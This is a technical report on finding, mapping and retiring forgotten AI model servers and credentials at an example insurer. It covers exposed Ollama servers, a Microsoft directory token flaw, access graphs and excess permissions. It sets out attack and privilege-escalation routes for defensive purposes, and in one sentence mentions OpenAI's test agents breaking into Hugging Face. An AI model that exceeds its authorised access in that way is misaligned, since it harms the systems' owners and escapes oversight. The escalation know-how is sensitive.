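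In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed Ollama's usual port every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 different internet addresses over the year, 26.4% of which appeared on only one day. They recorded about 4.8 million sightings over 362 days, or roughly 13,000 addresses on an average day. The daily average is more useful than the yearly total for judging how many servers an attacker can reach at any one time, because the yearly total counts the same server again whenever its internet provider gives it a new address.

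The lowest and most recent count is 7,675 open Ollama servers, which the security company Rapid7 found in a scan on 10 November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Rapid7 may have used a stricter definition of an open server, so the lower count doesn't establish that exposure has halved. For AI infrastructure as a whole, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys's count of exposed systems instead rose 63% in nine months, while the oldest software versions in its data barely changed.

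Xu and colleagues chose five known flaws in Ollama and tracked the addresses running versions from before each fix. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses later showed a fixed version. The share of operators who dealt with the problem must be higher, since some servers moved to a new address and others went offline or behind a firewall. Even so, very few owners seem to have upgraded a server and kept it at the same address.

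Rapid7 read the list of models on each server and found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, the list contained marker names left by outsiders. This method misses anyone who used a server without adding a model, and it can't distinguish a serious intruder from an automated scan that left a label. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a criminal service that searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount.

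Attackers can do more damage than stealing computing time if a model can run code or use other systems. More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised this ability, known as tool calling. Some of them may have had no tools connected, so that share is an upper limit on the hosts that posed the greater danger.

None of these studies would have found the insurer's fraud server, which has no address on the public internet. An attacker first needs a foothold inside the network, such as a handler's infected laptop, but the server is then as open as the ones Rapid7 counted.

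### The old interface to Microsoft's directory

An old interface can undermine newer controls even when a large company maintains it. Microsoft's Entra ID stores an organisation's users, groups and permissions, and logs people in to Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant. Programs once read and changed tenants through an interface called Azure AD Graph. Microsoft built a successor, Microsoft Graph, but the old interface still worked in July 2025, when the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema tested it.

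*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes two weaknesses that were dangerous together. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for a user when one service called another. Azure AD Graph did not properly check that the originating tenant named in a token was the one the caller was trying to enter, so, as Practical 365 explains, it accepted a token from one organisation as valid for any other. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in a different tenant, including a Global Admin, who can change everything in it. He tried this only on tenants he was allowed to access, but believes it would have worked on every tenant except probably those in the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments.

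Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, a newer set of rules that many organisations use and that can require a second login step or a company-managed device. Because the tokens bypassed these rules, customers could not have blocked the attack by choosing stricter settings. Nobody could revoke a token during the 24 hours it was valid.

Microsoft kept no log of the Actor tokens it issued. Microsoft Graph logs the calls it receives, but Azure AD Graph offered such logging only in a very limited preview. An intruder could therefore have read personal details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving a trace. Changes to a tenant usually left an audit entry that appeared to come from a genuine administrator. But these entries could be recognized because they combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange.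 Mollema published a search for this combination.

He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped applications from using credentials stored in a customer's tenant to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, so in effect only Microsoft's internal services could still get them. On 4 September it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 and told customers that they did not need to do anything. This was true of the repair, but SecurityWeek argues that the wording disguised how serious the danger had been.

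Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry. This is some evidence, since Microsoft can see more than its customers can, but customers cannot confirm that an intruder didn't read their data without changing it. This was the second such failure in about two years, after Microsoft's mail servers accepted business tokens signed with an old consumer key. Both times, an older part of the login system skipped a check that everything above it relied on.

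Old models can cause a milder version of this problem. An older model that is still reachable behind a router may lack safeguards that its successor has, although a newer model is not safer in every respect.

### How long an unpatched component can safely stay

Microsoft could close the Azure flaw for every customer within three days because it runs the service itself. With self-hosted software, a maintainer has to write the fix and then every operator has to install it. Orca reported SGLang's two network flaws on 4 February 2026. CERT/CC published them on 12 March, when no official patch existed, and had added the fixed version to its notice by 7 April. Attackers could therefore read about the flaws for up to 26 days before operators had an official fix. Operators who install updates slowly, as most of the Ollama owners apparently did, stay exposed for much longer.

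AI systems that can find and use such flaws may shorten the time before the first attack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, gathered the views of former US officials and security experts in August, a month after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The experts warned that ageing systems could offer similar ways into government networks. Their warning is informed opinion, and it doesn't establish how often AI systems find flaws in old code or how many days an operator then has before an attack.

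ShadowMQ helps explain why old code would suffer most if AI makes flaws easier to find. Oligo's researchers found one bad pattern and then looked for it in one project after another. An AI system that can read code is well suited to this repetitive search, and the maintainers of an active project can run the same search and publish fixes. TorchServe has no maintainers to do this, so attackers would know about more of its flaws and its users still wouldn't get patches.

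The fraud server's five years without a known attack are therefore weak evidence that it will stay safe once someone publishes a flaw in its software. After that, the server is safe only while no attacker can connect to it, and the insurer doesn't currently know who can.

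## Finding what is still running

To learn who can connect to the fraud server, the insurer needs a list of everything that runs on its network, but no single record is complete. A model registry, the catalogue in which teams enter the models they train or use, omits any model that nobody remembered to enter, and a network log omits anything that sent no traffic while the log was on. The insurer therefore has to collect several lists with different gaps and compare them.

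A sensible order to search is declared records, observed activity, source code and then identity records. Declared records are the easiest to collect, and they supply names for things that appear in later searches only as addresses or account numbers.

| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses | What a false result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Models that a team entered, often with a version and an owner | Models older than the registry, and jobs that only call a model | An entry for a model that someone switched off years ago |
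| Deployment files | Programs that engineers start from shared instructions | Programs that someone started by hand | A file for a service that nobody ever launched |
| Bills of materials | Packages, and sometimes models, inside a program | Programs older than the practice of making such lists | An installed package that never runs |
| Network flows | Which address contacted which, on what port and when | Components that stayed silent | A security scanner that looks like a dependent because it contacts every port |
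| Name lookups | Programs that look up a server or provider by name | Programs that use a numeric address | A monitoring tool that looks up a name and never uses the service |
| Process lists | Everything running at that moment | Jobs that run at other hours | A program that crashes and restarts all day without doing any work |
| Graphics-processor use | Large models, whatever their owners named them | Small models on ordinary processors | A training experiment that looks like a live model |
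| Invoices | Rented models and forgotten cloud accounts | Free services and machines the company owns | A charge for reserved capacity that nobody uses |
| Source code | Model names, server addresses and keys that programmers wrote down | Scripts outside the code repository | A match in code that no longer runs |
| Identity records | Keys, service accounts and OAuth grants | Programs that call an open server without logging in | An account that looks idle because the log is short |

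### Declared records

Engineers use deployment files to specify which programs the cluster scheduler should run. These files are most useful when compared with the scheduler's own list of running programs. If a program on that list has no deployment file, somebody probably started it by hand, and the reason may not be written down anywhere.

A bill of materials would help the insurer find every copy of TorchServe. It would help less with the flaws that spread between model servers, because files copied from another project usually don't show up as packages.

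Companies can make these records more complete by automating them. Microsoft says its tools record about 80% of its software assets when a team creates them and the rest within 24 hours. That works for new assets in systems the tools cover, but the insurer's batch job dates from 2019, and nobody has had a reason to register it since.

Declared records can also name the wrong owner. Pillar Security's *Discovery of Outdated or Orphaned AI Assets*, an entry in the security vendor's list of AI risks, gives an illustrative example of an experimental model that still runs on an unpatched server after the team that built it has left. A registry could easily still list that team as the owner.

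The insurer's gateway has its own list, which includes the agent platform and the orchestrator but not the batch job, because the job bypasses the gateway. An engineer who assumed this list was complete would have no reason to look for the job.

### Observed activity

Network flows reveal the job. A flow record contains the two addresses, the port, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. An engineer pulls a month of flows to the fraud server and groups them by sender. One sender is the orchestrator, which calls the server throughout the working day. The others are addresses nobody recognises, and one of them connects each night just after two.

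The address alone may not identify the job, because a cluster often gives a program a new address each time it starts. By morning the address may belong to something else. The easiest solution is to list the running programs the following night, while the job is active. Also, if the scheduler puts the job and the server on the same machine, their traffic may never cross the network equipment where the insurer logs flows. Recording flows on each machine avoids this.

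The other kinds of observation would probably have missed the job. It uses the server's numeric address, so it makes no name lookup. A process list taken mid-afternoon wouldn't include it. The fraud model may well be small enough to run on ordinary processors, in which case a survey of graphics processors would miss the server too.

Mirkovic, Bartlett and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem on the internet, where researchers watch traffic to infer which addresses are in use. They point out that every observer has an incomplete view, which depends on how long it watches, how much of the traffic passes it, and whether anyone contacts a given address in that time. In the same way, a month of the insurer's flows can miss a job that runs at the end of each quarter.

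Some products look for idle models automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *Don’t Let Inactive AI Models Linger* (2025) describes one that reads cloud logs, shows when someone last used each model, and flags any model with no activity for 30 days. This is a reasonable way to find abandoned experiments, but it misses legacy components that are still active. It wouldn't flag the fraud server even if the orchestrator stopped using it tomorrow, because the nightly job would still generate activity. The 30-day limit would also wrongly flag a model that runs once a quarter.

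Invoices are a good way to find models that a department rented on its own. The insurer's leftover API key won't appear on them, because an unused key usually costs nothing.

### Source code

Code searches can find components that haven't run recently. Suppose the orchestrator contains a fallback that calls another old model whenever the fraud server fails to respond. The fallback makes no network traffic until that happens, but the old model's address is in the code.

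The engineer searches for model names, the addresses and ports of known servers, and the libraries that programs use to call them. Many programs read these details from a settings file or an environment variable, so the search has to include those too. A match may be a comment, a test or a function that nothing calls any more, so the engineer checks whether the matching file is in the version of the program that is running.

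At the insurer, a search of the code repository finds the orchestrator but misses the batch job, because its script is on a shared drive, so it is worth searching again after looking at the network. Once the engineer has seen the nightly calls, searching the shared drives for the fraud server's numeric address should find the script, and perhaps copies that other people have adapted.

### Identity records

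The remaining lists, which can be long, come from the systems that issue credentials: cloud accounts, the company directory, the databases and the services that store OAuth grants. On a Microsoft forum, sunilkumarcherukuri (2025) described an organisation with more than 1,000 applications in its directory and no clear idea of how many were in use. Many entries in such a directory come from outside the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use the Microsoft Graph to Report Service Principal Sign-In Activity* (2024) counted 563 applications in one directory that belonged to a single Microsoft tenant, and notes that Microsoft owns others too. Separating these out first makes the list much easier to read.

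The next step is to check when each identity last logged in. According to Practical 365's *Sign-in Logs and Audit Records Track User Activity*, Microsoft's directory service keeps its sign-in log for only 30 days, so an account used by a quarterly job can appear to have no sign-ins. A reply to sunilkumarcherukuri recommends a separate report that shows when each service identity was last used and covers well over 30 days.

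OAuth grants need their own search because users create them without involving an administrator. Microsoft offers an inventory of applications connected to its own directory, Google Workspace and Salesforce, along with the permissions they use. Such an inventory could have shown Vercel's administrators that a presentation tool had broad access to an employee's account. It wouldn't include grants in services the company hasn't connected to the inventory.

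Identity records can mislead the insurer about the batch job. The job doesn't log in to the fraud server, and the claims database logs the nightly reads under the server's own account. An engineer who saw the 2 a.m. burst of reads could reasonably conclude that the server runs a nightly task. Only the flow log shows that something else is calling the server. The job does need an account to save its file on the shared drive, and that account is the best lead to whoever set up the job.

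### Matching the lists and naming an owner

Each list uses a different name for the same component. The fraud server might be "fraud-score-3" in the registry, a numeric address and port in the flow log, and "svc-fraud" in the database. To match these entries, an engineer inspects the running program and records its address, port, the file it started from and the account it uses.

The result for the claims assistant might look like this:

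| Component | Gateway's list | Model registry | Network flows | Code repository | Identity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud server (2021) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch job (2019) | No | No | Yes | No | Only its account on the shared drive |
| Leftover API key | No | No | No | No | Yes |

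Each gap between the lists needs its own explanation. A model in the registry but not on the network may be off, or it may run only once a year. A program on the network but in no declared record is either new or forgotten. The leftover key appears in only one list, and the insurer would have missed it by stopping after the network search.

Each component then needs an owner who is responsible for it and has the authority to switch it off. Useful clues are who last changed it, who pays for it, who created its account and who reads its output. For the batch job, the engineer might start with the people who have access to the folder where the scores go. If nobody accepts responsibility, the team that runs the machines should take over the component temporarily, with a date by which a manager must name a permanent owner. Recording a team or a post as well as a person is safer, because people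 leave. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes an inventory of this kind, which records the ownership of equipment on the company's production network and whether the equipment's built-in software meets company standards.

Acquisitions make this harder. Suppose the insurer bought a smaller motor insurer in 2023. The smaller company's models were never in the insurer's registry, its cloud bills may still go to its old finance department, and the engineers who understood its systems may have left. The two companies may also use the same range of private network addresses, so one address in a flow log could refer to two machines. Horizons Consulting argues that buyers underestimate what they have taken on because people can still log in and email still arrives. The firm sells help with such mergers, but its argument is plausible.

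The insurer should therefore run the whole search separately inside the company it bought, starting with invoices, contracts and domain names, which are likely to survive a change of staff. The search can also use Microsoft's directory product, which Microsoft says discovers related tenants, including test tenants and ones that employees created themselves.

### Estimating what no list contains

Even after a careful search, some components will be missing from every list. Biologists developed a method for estimating how many fish and waterfowl they haven't seen, and in principle it works for software too.

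Suppose the insurer's registry contains 120 components, its network logs show 90, and 60 are in both. Together the two lists contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different components. Of the 90 on the network, 60 were also in the registry, which is two-thirds. If the registry contains two-thirds of all components, and it has 120 entries, the total must be 180. As a formula, with M components in one list, C in the other and R in both:

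N = M × C / R = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

About 30 components would then be in neither list.

This calculation assumes that being in one list doesn't affect a component's chance of being in the other, and that every component has the same chance of appearing in a given list. It also assumes that nothing starts or stops for good during the search, that every entry is a real component that still works, and that the engineer has matched the entries correctly.

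The first two assumptions are the least realistic. A team that looks after its model tends to register it and also to run it regularly. A forgotten component often has no registry entry and may run rarely or on a part of the network that nobody records. To see how much this matters, suppose the same 120, 90 and 60 come from two groups:

| Group | In the registry | On the network | In both | Estimate | True number |
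|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | 100 | 70 | 56 | 125 | 125 |
| Forgotten | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Both groups together | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 | 225 |

In this example, the insurer has 225 components, and 75 of them are in neither list, rather than the estimated 30. Of those 75, 64 are forgotten. The estimate is too low because 56 of the 60 components in both lists are maintained. The overlap therefore mostly measures how well the registry covers maintained components, which makes the registry look more complete than it is.

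Splitting the components into groups before calculating, perhaps by year of creation, gives the right answer here. But the estimate for the forgotten group depends on only four components appearing in both lists. With three, it would be 133, and with five, 80. Splitting also doesn't account for components that neither method could ever find. If the insurer had another 40 of those, the two lists would stay the same.

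Careless record-keeping, by contrast, tends to make the estimate too high. If 20 of the registry entries that nobody saw on the network are for models that no longer run, the registry lists 100 running components, and the estimate falls to 150. If 15 components are in both lists under different names and the engineer fails to match them, the true overlap is 75 and the estimate should be 144, with 9 unseen. The insurer should clean up the lists before treating the result as a minimum.

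Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) used the method to estimate how many internet addresses were in use, in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*. They found 524 million by sending a test message to every allocated address, and 714 million after adding six other sources, such as the logs of a gaming platform. To test the method, they hid the size of each source in turn and estimated it from the others. The two-list formula was right for one of the seven sources and too low for the other six, but it always came closer than a count of the addresses already seen.

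With three or more lists, analysts can estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other and correct for it. Zander and colleagues did this with a statistical model that was right for five sources and almost right for a sixth. Their final estimate was at least 950 million to 1.09 billion addresses. They thought this was still probably too low, partly because none of their sources could detect servers on private networks, such as the insurer's fraud server.

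The insurer could use its identity records as a third list, but with 150 known components, some of the overlaps would be very small, which would make the statistical model unreliable. A simpler check is to choose a few machines at random and account for every program on them by hand. If the engineer keeps finding programs that aren't on any of the lists, the search isn't finished.

### Microsoft's search of its own systems

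The largest published example of such a search comes from Microsoft's security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) says the company has decommissioned 1.4 million unused applications, but doesn't say over what period. Microsoft had reported 730,000 in September 2024 and a further 83,000 in November 2025, so the new figure may be a running total.

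The July announcement gives no number for inactive tenants. The last total is in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025), which reported that the company had removed 6.3 million, including 550,000 since the previous September. In November 2025 Microsoft reported another 560,000 unused and aged tenants. The two periods may overlap, so adding the two figures could count some tenants twice.

These figures come from Microsoft, which says in *Operationalizing security* that it checks its numbers internally before publishing them. But the company has an obvious interest in showing progress after recent intrusions. The counts cover applications and tenants of all kinds, not just AI systems. Many of the tenants may have been empty test environments, which are much easier to judge than a batch job whose output somebody might still read.

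Microsoft also reports that it tracks more than 98% of its production infrastructure centrally, up from 97% in April 2025. A company can calculate such a percentage only from the assets it has some record of or has estimated. The insurer's registry contains 120 of its 150 known components, so the insurer could report 80% coverage, but in the example with two groups the registry would cover only 53% of all components.

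Microsoft kept removing unused tenants after the first 5.75 million, and it says that preventing them from reappearing is harder than removing them. It now automatically registers new tenants with its security response system and sets strict time limits on test tenants. The insurer can start with something much smaller, such as an alert whenever an unfamiliar program contacts the fraud server.

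## Working out what each component can reach

The insurer now knows that the batch job and the fraud server exist, but not what an attacker who took over either of them could reach. The permissions listed beside each account usually understate its access, because the account can gain more through groups, other identities, other programs and stored passwords.

### Permissions that an account holds indirectly

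In the simplest case, an administrator gives a permission to a group, and every member gets it, although it isn't on any member's own list of permissions. Groups can also contain other groups. Policy Analyzer, Google Cloud's tool for checking who has access to what, lists a group's members only if the user turns on an option, and shows at most 1,000 members per group.

An account may also have the right to act as another account. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* explains how these rights can form a chain, in which someone uses a service account in one project to impersonate one in a second project, and then one in a third. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who should have access only to development data, but whose role mistakenly inherits from a "power user" role that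 can read the production database. Someone who checked only the permissions attached directly to her account wouldn't find her access to production data.

A component that can change another program's code can also use that program's identity. *KubeFence* (2025) points out that Kubernetes' access rules control which objects an account may edit, but not what it puts in them. An account that may update a program's deployment can therefore replace the program's code, unless another control prevents it. Permission to write a file can have the same effect. TorchServe runs any Python code in a model file, so anyone who can replace the file can take over the server.

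Finally, programs share accounts and leave passwords in files. If two programs log in with the same account, an attacker who takes over either one gets everything the account can do. If a folder contains a database password, anyone who can read the folder can log in to the database. Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2026) reports readable credentials in the configuration files of 36% of the applications analysed, and gives 48% for a broader category that includes weakly protected passwords. These figures are only a rough guide, because Orchid sells software that looks for such problems and the applications are not a random sample.

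### The access graph

An access graph shows direct and indirect permissions together. Its nodes are identities, components and resources such as databases and queues. Each edge points from one node to another, and its label shows whether the first can call, act as, read, write or reconfigure the second. Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* describes a working graph of this kind for Kubernetes, with edges such as "Can Impersonate As" and "Has Permission To".

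A simplified graph of the claims assistant has 12 nodes and 11 edges:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Batch job | can act as | Job's own account |
| Job's own account | can write | Score file |
| Batch job | can call | Fraud server |
| Fraud server | can act as | Fraud service account |
| Fraud service account | can read | Claims database |
| Fraud service account | can write | Payments queue |
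| Orchestrator | can call | Fraud server |
| Orchestrator | can read | Policy records |
| Gateway | can call | Orchestrator |
| Agent platform | can call | Gateway |
| Agent platform | can write | Handlers' mailboxes |

A breadth-first search finds everything reachable from a chosen node, starting with its nearest neighbours:

1. Mark the starting node as found and put it in a waiting line.
2. Take the node at the front of the line and follow every edge that leaves it.
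3. If an edge leads to a node without a mark, mark that node and put it at the back of the line.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the line is empty. The marked nodes are the reachable set.

The search starts at the batch job and first finds the job's own account and the fraud server. The job's account leads to the score file. The server leads to the fraud service account, which leads to the claims database and the payments queue. No edges leave those two, so the search ends with six nodes besides the job. The batch job has no permission of its own on the database or the queue.

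The search handles each node once and follows each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, or O(V + E). In a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, one search takes at most about 6,000 steps. Searching from every node takes about 6 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Sitharaman and colleagues propose a more elaborate structure, whose edges can join more than two nodes, and report a tenfold speed-up over an older method in tests with 200 to 4,000 users. The insurer has little need for it, since collecting correct edges will take far longer than searching them.

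The result is a worst case, because a "can call" edge doesn't always give the caller control. The batch job normally gets only scores from the fraud server. It can read the claims database only if it can make the server run its instructions, for example through an unpatched flaw. The search is therefore worth running a second time without the "can call" edges. The batch job then reaches only its own account and the score file, so the other four nodes depend on the call to the fraud server. Nobody has maintained that server for years, so the insurer should take the worst case seriously.

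A caller can cause some effects that it has no permission to cause directly, even when the component it calls has no flaw. For example, if a server puts a payout on hold whenever it gives a high score, anyone who can request scores may be able to trigger a hold.

The same search also works backwards. By following the edges back from the payments queue, the insurer finds everything that might be able to write to it: the fraud service account, the fraud server, the batch job, the orchestrator, the gateway and the agent platform.

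### One more edge

Suppose the engineer who drew the graph missed a permission. In 2021 the fraud team let the server's service account edit any program in its part of the cluster, so that the server could restart itself with a new model. In 2026 another team installed the agent platform in the same part. The old permission also covers the agent platform, so the graph needs an edge to it from the fraud service account, labelled "can reconfigure".

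| Steps from the batch job | Original graph | With the added edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job's own account, fraud server | The same |
| 2 | Score file, fraud service account | The same |
| 3 | Claims database, payments queue | The same, plus the agent platform |
| 4 | – | Gateway, handlers' mailboxes |
| 5 | – | Orchestrator |
| 6 | – | Policy records |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

One edge has extended the batch job's reach from six other nodes to all eleven. An attacker who started at a forgotten job from 2019 could rewrite the 2026 agent platform and send email from the claims handlers' mailboxes. The gateway would log any requests the altered platform sent through it, but they would look like the platform's ordinary requests. The orchestrator can call the fraud server, so the graph now contains a loop. The search still ends because it never puts a node in the line twice.

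Some edges begin at a resource, such as a file or database. If the claims database contained a password for another system, the graph would need a "can act as" edge from the database to the account that the password opens. If the server executes a model file, the graph needs a "can reconfigure" edge from the file to the server. Engineers will miss these routes if they assume that no edges start at files or databases.

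An access graph also goes out of date. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked the permissions of programs' identities in one large Azure tenant over time and found persistent patterns of growing access that a single snapshot does not show. One tenant can't establish how common this is, but the insurer's example shows how it happens, since a search in 2025 would have found no route to the agent platform, which did not exist yet.

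### Permissions that nobody uses

The next question is which of these permissions the components need. Excess access is the set of permissions granted minus the set of permissions used. Microsoft calls a similar comparison "permissions gap analysis". Suppose the fraud service account holds 14 permissions and has used 3 of them in the past 90 days:

excess = granted − used = 14 − 3 = 11

| Permission | Number | Used in 90 days |
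|---|---|---|
| Look up a claim, read a customer's earlier claims, put a payout on hold | 3 | Yes |
| Read bank details, medical reports, witness statements and staff notes | 4 | No |
| Add, change and delete payouts | 3 | No |
| Release a payout from hold | 1 | No |
| Read the standby copy of the claims database | 1 | No |
| Load the previous version of the model | 1 | No |
| Edit programs in the same part of the cluster | 1 | No |

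The right to edit other programs accounts for the whole increase from six reachable nodes to eleven, and the right to read staff notes adds none. The insurer can rerun the search without each unused permission in turn to see which ones extend the account's reach. It can then consider how sensitive the rest are, because the number of reachable nodes doesn't measure danger. For example, the three rights over payouts may add no nodes, but they could let an attacker pay himself.

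Some of the 11 may be necessary. The server reads the standby database only if the main one fails, and it loads the previous model only if a new one misbehaves. It is possible that neither has happened in the past 90 days. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* describes a similar difficulty with unused roles that a setup tool created automatically. The author couldn't tell whether anyone would need them to rebuild a cluster in an emergency, and argues that such doubts lead security teams to do nothing. It is better to ask the owner which recovery procedure uses each permission, and then rehearse that procedure, than to guess or leave everything in place. Emergency permissions can also go in a separate account that staff turn on only when they need it.

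Google Cloud tries to predict such needs automatically. To make recommendations, it compares an account's permissions with those the account used over at most 90 days, then uses a machine-learning model to pick out unused permissions the account will probably need. The model learns partly from permissions that customers often use together. To protect privacy, Google removes usage patterns that are too rare, so the model is probably weakest on a single insurer's unusual recovery steps.

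A permission can also appear used when the component doesn't need it. The claims database logs the legacy batch job's nightly reads under the fraud server's account, which makes some of that account's access look necessary. Google Cloud counts a permission as used even if a program only tests whether it has that permission. AWS also counts denied attempts to use a service.

An alternative is to work out from a program's source code which permissions it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) did this for 789 applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. Its tool found each call to a cloud service in the code, looked up the permission the call required, and subtracted the required permissions from the granted ones. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. One typical task-list application gave all five of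 its functions the same six permissions, although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

The average is misleading by itself, because only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant every action whose name fits a pattern. A single wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service grants 106 actions. A more useful finding is that 18.8% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain more access. The applications came from public GitHub projects, so large companies' private systems may do better or worse.

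Like a code search for components, this method covers fallbacks that rarely run, but it can't find a recovery step done by hand. For the fraud server, the insurer should use both methods and question any permission that neither one explains.

### What cloud access analysers report

The large cloud providers sell tools that do part of this work, such as AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it reports outsiders who can use a resource, insiders who can use selected resources, and roles, keys and permissions unused for a chosen period. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool analyzes outside access by translating policies into logical statements and checking what they allow, not whether anyone has used the access. In rare unclear cases, it reports access that may not exist, which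 is safer than missing real access.

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer can show who can read a particular dataset, for example, and *Analyze allow policies* says the tool can now check agents' identities too. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, which covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, looks for inactive identities and excessive permissions. It also shows "attack paths", which are routes an attacker could follow to a sensitive resource.

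These tools are useful for drawing a first version of the graph, but each covers only some of the nodes and edges. AWS's (2025) announcement of its analysis of insiders' access mentioned its relational database service, which hosts table-based databases. But the six resource types listed in AWS's technical reference, *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria*, include only saved snapshots of those databases, not the live databases, and don't include message queues. If the insurer kept a relational claims database and a payments queue on AWS, this analysis would cover neither, although they are the two resources that matter most.

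Policy Analyzer checks for impersonation only if the user requests it through the API or command-line tool. It then looks for six permissions that let someone use a service account. DZone notes that these don't include the right to change the account's own access policy, and that right is indeed absent from the official list. Someone who has it could grant themselves one of the six permissions and then use the account. Google also reports impersonation rights that cross projects in its recommendations, but rates every such finding "low" severity. An administrator who deals with the most severe findings first could easily never get to them.

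Changes to a tool can also make an organisation look safer than it is. In November 2025 Microsoft stopped showing attack paths that use plain-text keys unless its paid security plan protects both ends of the path, and warned that customers might see fewer paths. In December it announced that it would no longer include the identities of AWS servers and serverless programs when looking for inactive accounts, though a legacy component is likely to have that kind of identity.

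### Where the analysers stop

Access analysers often have little information about which data a component has read. AWS keeps records for at least 400 days of which services an account has used, but its records of individual actions cover only management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, and not ordinary access to the data inside. According to the consultancy Xebia, an engineer can learn that a role used the storage service but not which bucket or object it accessed. A separate AWS log can record such reads, but AWS says customers have to set this up beforehand and pay extra. If the insurer hadn't done so, it couldn't find out later which customer files the fraud server had read.

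AWS also doesn't track use of the "PassRole" permission, which lets an account assign a role to a cloud service. An attacker who has this permission and can start a new machine may be able to give the machine a more powerful role, then use that role from the machine. A lack of recorded use is therefore not a good reason to remove the permission or to assume it is harmless.

Many permissions exist only inside an application. The claims database, for example, has its own accounts and rules about which tables each account may read, and a tool that analyses cloud policies does not cover them. Orchid Security found that 67% of non-human accounts in the applications it analysed logged in and got their permissions within the application, without a central directory. Google's tools also leave out Kubernetes' access rules, so they would miss the fraud service account's right to edit the agent platform.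 Microsoft added those rules to its graph in October 2024. Google's Policy Analyzer can also overstate access, because it ignores policies that deny a permission.

An analysis of the insurer's AWS policies also misses credentials that work outside the cloud account, such as the leftover API key and the OAuth grants for the handlers' mailboxes. AWS can detect that another company's account can open one of the insurer's storage buckets, but it can't identify which people or programs in that company have access, because it doesn't examine the other account.

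The batch job's call to the fraud server is missing from the graph because the server doesn't check its callers, so there is no permission for a policy analyser to find. The insurer has to add that edge itself, using the network flows that revealed the job.

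## Deciding whether to retire, contain or keep a component

The insurer's access graph shows what an attacker could reach from each component. The insurer now has to decide whether to retire each component, contain it, or keep it with its current access. Keeping a component means having somebody own it, patch it and check its permissions, not just leaving it running.

### The facts that decide

The decision depends mainly on five facts: what an attacker could reach from the component, which outsiders can connect to it, whether anyone still fixes its flaws, who depends on it, and what a replacement would cost. The first three show how much harm to expect if the component stays as it is, and the other two show how hard it will be to remove.

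A component built in-house can lose support without any announcement. Software supported by internal staff may become legacy when the people with the right skills leave, according to *Managing the risks of legacy IT*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency. Something similar happened to the fraud server when its developers moved to the agent project.

| Component | Reach | Who can use or alter it | Support | Dependents | Replacement | Decision |
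|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover API key | The insurer's account with a model provider | Anyone with a copy | None | None known | Not needed | Retire now |
| Batch job | Score file, and possibly everything the fraud server can reach | Anyone who can edit its script | None | Perhaps readers of the score file | Already running | Retire after finding any readers |
| Fraud server | Claims database, payments queue, agent platform | Anyone inside the network | None | Orchestrator, batch job | Not yet built | Contain now, retire later |
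| Orchestrator | Policy records, fraud server | Gateway | Its own team | Gateway, agent platform | Not needed | Keep |

The key is the easiest case, since nothing seems to depend on it and revoking it takes almost no effort. The fraud server is the hardest because its reach and lack of support are good reasons to remove it, but the claims assistant can't score claims without it. The insurer can contain the server within days and spend the following months building a replacement.

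Judging each component separately can understate the total risk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises security chiefs to report the combined risk of all their legacy systems to management, because it is much higher than the risk of any one system.

### When an old layer is worth keeping

The best argument for keeping an old layer comes from control engineering. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which gives a machine two controllers. The complex controller performs better, but engineers can't prove that it always works. They have verified that the simple one can keep the machine stable from a known range of conditions.

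The complex controller normally runs the machine. A small piece of decision logic checks that the simple controller could still recover from the machine's current state. If the machine gets close to a state the simple controller couldn't recover from, the decision logic switches control to the simple controller. Safety therefore depends on the decision logic and the simple controller, and engineers can improve the complex controller without having to prove it perfect.

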